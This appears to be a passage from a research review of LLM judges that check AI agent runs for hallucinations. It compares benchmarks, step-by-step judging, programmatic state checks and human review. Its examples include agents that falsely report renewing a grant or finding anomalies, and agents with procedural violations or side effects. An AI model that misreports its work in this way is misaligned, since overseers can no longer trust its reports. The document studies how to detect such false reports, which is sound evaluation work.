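Long runs are a plausible cause of failure. On AgentHallu, GPT-5 found the responsible step in 40.3% of hallucinated runs with up to five steps, but in only 23.9% of those with 11 or more. The average for three models fell from 29.9% to 11.4%. But a random guess is also less likely to be right in a longer run, with a chance of at least 20% for up to five steps and at most 9% for 11 or more. Longer runs may also involve harder questions. To isolate the effect of length, researchers could add correct but irrelevant steps to the same runs and see whether the judges' accuracy falls.

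Missing information about the task seems to matter less, at least on tau2-bench. Advani gave three judges the full specification of what the agent should have achieved, but they still struggled to tell whether it had succeeded. On the same set of runs, the specification raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC from 0.576 to 0.632 and GPT-4o's from 0.488 to 0.529, while Llama 3.3 70B's barely changed.

The experiments don't isolate the effect of the definition either. AgentHallu's prompt and labels seem inconsistent about unnecessary tool calls, but nobody has shown how much a better prompt would help. Researchers could easily test this by giving the judges the annotators' list of error types and rerunning the same test.

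The evidence is clearest for the effect of unfamiliar data, though only for specially trained judges. Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on HaluCheck, using 2,500 hallucinated and 2,500 clean examples from each of three sets (Chinese text, English text and English agent runs). The trained models did better on new HaluCheck items and on Chinese text from outside HaluCheck, but worse on outside English text and on AgentHallu's agent runs. The comparison is between the same models before and after training, so differences between judges can't explain the result. The models probably learned to recognize HaluCheck's planted errors rather than hallucinations in general.

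This doesn't directly test whether skill at judging text carries over to agents, which would require training a judge only on text and then testing it on agent runs. AgentHallu has the closest comparison, in which three judges' F1 scores were on average about 18 points lower on agent runs than on three text benchmarks. But AgentHallu excludes runs on which its four screening models agreed, so the gap could come from how the runs were selected as well as from the change from text to agents. Developers should assume that a good score on text does not carry over until a test on runs like their own shows otherwise.

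### Changing how the judge reads a run

In step-by-step judging, the judge sees the run one step at a time and stops at the first step that it considers hallucinated. On AgentHallu, this raised GPT-5's score for finding the responsible step above Gemini's 41.1%:

| Judge | Responsible step, whole run | Responsible step, step by step | F1 for the run, whole run | F1 for the run, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
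| GPT-5 | 32.7% | 42.7% | 70.2 | 68.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 19.0% | 35.9% | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.2% | 31.2% | 51.8 | 52.2 |

The gain is probably real, because the method addresses a known weakness. When the judge evaluates the misreading in step 3 of the clinic run, it hasn't seen the false report in step 6, so it can't choose that step instead. But the method also gives the judge more chances to flag an error, and a judge that flags more runs can score higher on this measure without getting better at picking the right step. Liu, Yang and colleagues don't report recall for the step-by-step method, so we can't separate the two effects.

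The method also used about 3.4 times as many tokens with GPT-5. Since it does not improve the verdict on the whole run, a developer could first judge each run as a whole and then check only the flagged runs step by step. This would save money but would not locate errors in runs that the first check failed to flag.

Letting the judge reason before answering helped it less with locating errors than with judging the whole run. With thinking mode on, Qwen3-32B's F1 for the whole run rose from 51.8 to 58.6, while its score for finding the step containing the error rose from 21.2% to 23.5%.

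Comparing the clinic agent's report with its tool results would expose its false claim that it had renewed the grant. A plain program could catch simpler cases, such as the chiller agent reporting anomalies after its detector had returned nothing.

In a related test, Advani removed everything the agent wrote, leaving the judges only the user's requests and the tool outputs. AUROC rose for three judges and fell for two compared with the complete run, and none scored above 0.605. Removing misleading text is therefore not enough on its own. Because this also removed the agent's claims, the test did not measure how well a judge could match each claim to a specific tool result.

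### Checking what the agent changed

A program can often check the state of the software directly after a run. In the clinic example, it would read the status of the grant request from the database. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared such programs with an LLM judge on 120 tasks in which agents operated desktop software. The programs agreed with human verdicts on 113 tasks, and the judge agreed on 95. The judge relied mainly on what was visible on the screen, where a nearly correct result can look finished and part of the output may have scrolled out of view.

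This is the strongest evidence for any of the remedies, because both methods assessed the same runs. However, each task needs its own program, which is practical for a benchmark and common actions such as refunds, but much less so for open-ended requests.

Fixed rules can also be too strict. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) had experts label more than 1,300 runs by web agents, then compared those labels with the verdicts of 12 LLM judges and of the rules built into existing benchmarks. The rules rejected many runs that the experts accepted, so some agents looked less successful than they were. For example, a rule that requires the exact text "fell by 12%" would reject "down 12%". People should check a sample of the runs that a program rejects, especially when the program is new.

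Checking the final state also reveals little about how the agent got there. For example, a clinic agent that misread −12% as −21% would still pass. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues, who found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the runs that an earlier version of tau2-bench counted as successes. A related problem is that an agent can renew the right grant but also delete a file. *AgentRewardBench* helps with this by asking its experts to label unwanted side effects separately.

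An LLM judge could gather its own evidence by opening files, querying a database or running code. According to *SkillTV-Bench* (2026), this might help because the evidence in long runs is spread across tool calls, logs and files, and judges can trust a polished result too much or fail to inspect the evidence behind it. The benchmark packages each run with its instructions and the files it produced for a judge to examine. *AJ-Bench* (2026) also tests judges that act as agents, alongside ordinary judges that receive only the instruction and the run.

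More steps do not guarantee better judgment, though. *OpenComputer*'s judge used a two-stage agentic process and still agreed with people on 18 fewer tasks than the programs did. Access to the right evidence probably matters more than the number of steps. A judge with tools is also an agent, so it can misread a result or change the system it is inspecting. Developers should give it read-only access to a saved copy of the final state.

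Some runs are still too large for most models to read. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) requires judges to track progress on dozens of smaller goals over hundreds of steps, and a single request can contain 500 megabytes of screenshots. Only GPT-5.6 models could handle these requests. The newest models can therefore take in longer runs, but this doesn't show that they judge them accurately.

People can check the cases that automatic methods leave uncertain, but this is slow. Trajel's reviewers spent 8 to 12 minutes on each run, so 100 runs would take one person about 13 to 20 hours. If 20 of those 100 runs contained hallucinations, the 95% margin of error would be about 8 percentage points. A sample of that size can reveal that an evaluator is badly wrong, but it is too small to settle a close comparison between two agents.

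Which runs people review matters as much as how many. If they review only flagged runs, they will find false alarms but not what the evaluator missed. A useful sample includes randomly chosen runs that passed, plus extra runs in which the agent claimed to have changed something important. Reviewers should see the tool results and the final state, and they should record their own verdict before seeing the evaluator's.
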